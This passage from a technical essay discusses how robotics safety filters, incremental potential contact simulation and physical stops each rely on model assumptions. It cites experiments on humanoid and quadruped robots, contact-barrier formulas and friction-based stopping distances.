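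The margin also reduces the robot's working space. At 20 centimetres from the person, a tenth of the distance is 2 centimetres, and the margin uses up all of it. The filter then stops the robot from moving any closer, even if the job requires it to hand something over.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, tested a filter of this kind on a humanoid robot about 1.8 metres tall. The controller's model put the robot's mass at 96 kilograms, about 6% below the 102 measured on a scale. The filter still kept each hand within the permitted 62 centimetres of its shoulder while the robot balanced on one leg, although the commands would have moved the hands further.

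In simulation, the robot's parts were 20% heavier than the controller assumed, and its hands were commanded along paths that would hit its body. Two filters without a margin for disturbances prevented about half of the collisions. The robust filter, which has such a margin, prevented all of them with cautious settings but not with less cautious ones. Engineers usually start with cautious settings and relax them until the robot performs well enough, so the margin is not necessarily based on a measured bound on the error. Even in theory, this type of filter guarantees only that the robot stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set.

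A harder hardware test comes from Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, who rolled balls at a four-legged robot. One filter planned a short way ahead, and another corrected the robot's velocity in real time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot avoided every ball:

| Test | Planning filter | Real-time filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
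| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |

Yamaguchi and colleagues prove that the robot is safe if it follows its velocity commands accurately enough. But the real-time filter's model doesn't limit how fast the robot can move. When a fast ball requires a quicker dodge than the legs can manage, the filter issues a command that would be safe if the robot could carry it out, and the ball hits the robot. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the filter's failures partly to the missing speed limit and partly to the fact that the filter doesn't look ahead.

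Engineers can also train a filter. Oh and colleagues trained theirs against a simulated opponent that learned to choose the most harmful disturbances. Their simulated four-legged robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials with a simpler filter and 16% with no filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains the robot's policy with a learned filter already in place. The reward covers only the task, so the policy can't trade safety for reward. But errors in the learned filter rule out a formal guarantee, and the paper reports no safety statistics from its tests on a real humanoid. The optimizer also has many chances during training to find commands that the filter wrongly permits.

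### Walls that nothing can enter

Other methods guarantee that simulated bodies never overlap. Kaufman, Panozzo and co-authors (2021) introduced Rigid IPC (incremental potential contact), which simulates rigid bodies with contact and friction. No two bodies intersect at the end of any time step.

*Midas* (2022), a paper on a robotics simulator, explains how the underlying IPC method does this. The program measures the exact distance *d* between bodies and adds an energy that rises as they come together. *Irrotational Contact Fields* (2023) gives the energy as

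−*κ*(*d̂* − *d*)² ln(*d*/*d̂*)

when *d* is less than a chosen distance *d̂*, typically 0.1 to 1 millimetre, and zero otherwise. Here *κ* sets the strength of the repulsion. As the gap shrinks to nothing, the energy grows without limit, so overlapping would cost infinite energy.

The barrier isn't enough by itself, because a large movement could still jump over it. The program finds the bodies' next positions through a series of corrections, and checks the whole path of each correction for collisions. If a correction would move a point 8 millimetres towards a wall 1 millimetre away, the program applies less than an eighth of it. This prevents tunnelling, however thin the wall is.

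The guarantee requires a starting state without overlap. *S4R* (2026) notes that IPC can preserve such a state but cannot create one, so the guarantee would not apply to a can that starts partly inside a basket wall. The collision check can also take a lot of computation. According to *An Efficient Multilevel Preconditioned Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Method for Incremental Potential Contact* (2026), a single stiff contact can restrict motion throughout the simulation, because the standard method scales back every body's movement by the same amount.

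Simulated bodies can also move incorrectly without overlapping. *Irrotational Contact Fields* warns that IPC may reach a solution that doesn't satisfy the original physical laws, and *No Free Slide* (2023) is about spurious contact forces in IPC. Rigid IPC would block any exploit that requires passing through a wall, but it would not have prevented box surfing, in which agents moved by applying forces to themselves. It also can't correct a wall the designer put in the wrong place.

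### Effects that nobody bounded

The safe friction value of 0.3 protects the delivery robot only while the real friction is at least that high. On an oily patch with a friction of 0.2, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop from its permitted speed. The robot can also fail on a dry floor, where the bound on friction is correct, because the formula has no term for the delay before the brakes respond. If that delay is 0.2 seconds, the robot travels 0.6 metres before it starts braking and stops after 1.7 metres in total.

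A designer who anticipates these effects can allow for them by setting a stricter limit. To be safe on floors with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the speed limit has to be about 1.7 metres per second, half of what would be safe on the dry floor. The robot then drives at half speed even if the floor is never oily.

Both problems appear in a hardware experiment in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026). They built a test bench that vibrates like a car's drivetrain, including the play between its gears, and combined a conventional controller with a learned correction of fixed maximum size. They prove that the system's state eventually stays within a calculable limit, whatever the policy has learned, provided that outside disturbances and the model's error are also bounded.

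Yonezawa and colleagues trained the policies in simulators whose masses, damping and gear play varied by up to 50% either way, then ran them on the bench without further training. In the first test, the tracking error was 0.234 for the combined controller, 0.263 for the conventional controller alone, 0.400 for policies trained with domain randomization alone, and 0.739 without control. They describe the purely learned policies as conservative and suggest that the simulators varied too widely for the policies to learn to handle each effect well.

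The combined controller also did worse at preventing overshoot than it had in simulation. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that the motor had extra friction and that the springs' force wasn't proportional to their stretch. The training simulators included neither effect. They list this vulnerability to unanticipated effects as a limitation. The bench's damping also changes as it ages, so a bound that is correct when the designer measures it may not stay correct.

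### Steel stops come from models too

Defenders of modelled constraints can reply that physical constraints face the same difficulty, because an engineer has to calculate how strong a steel stop must be and can get this wrong. If the engineer uses the 96-kilogram figure for the humanoid robot and designs a stop to absorb its kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, the stop will be designed for 48 joules. The real robot has a mass of 102 kilograms, so it has 51 joules at that speed. Engineers deal with this by making the stop stronger than the calculation requires, which is another way of keeping the error on the safe side.

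The reply is correct, but the stop depends on fewer assumptions in operation. For the stop, the engineer needs upper limits on the robot's mass and speed. A safety filter also needs accurate sensors, a fast enough program and working brakes. The two can also fail differently. If the stop absorbs its full 48 joules before it breaks, the robot continues with 3 joules, at about a quarter of its original speed. If a filter's sensor wrongly shows a clear path, the robot may not slow down at all.

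A physical limit offers no protection, however, if the designer sets it at the wrong value. Suppose the engineer of the delivery robot fits a gearbox that prevents it from driving faster than 4 metres per second, a figure from the model with a friction of 0.8. No policy can exceed that speed, but the robot still needs 2.0 metres to stop. A software limit of 3.0 metres per second would have kept the stopping distance within 1.5 metres.
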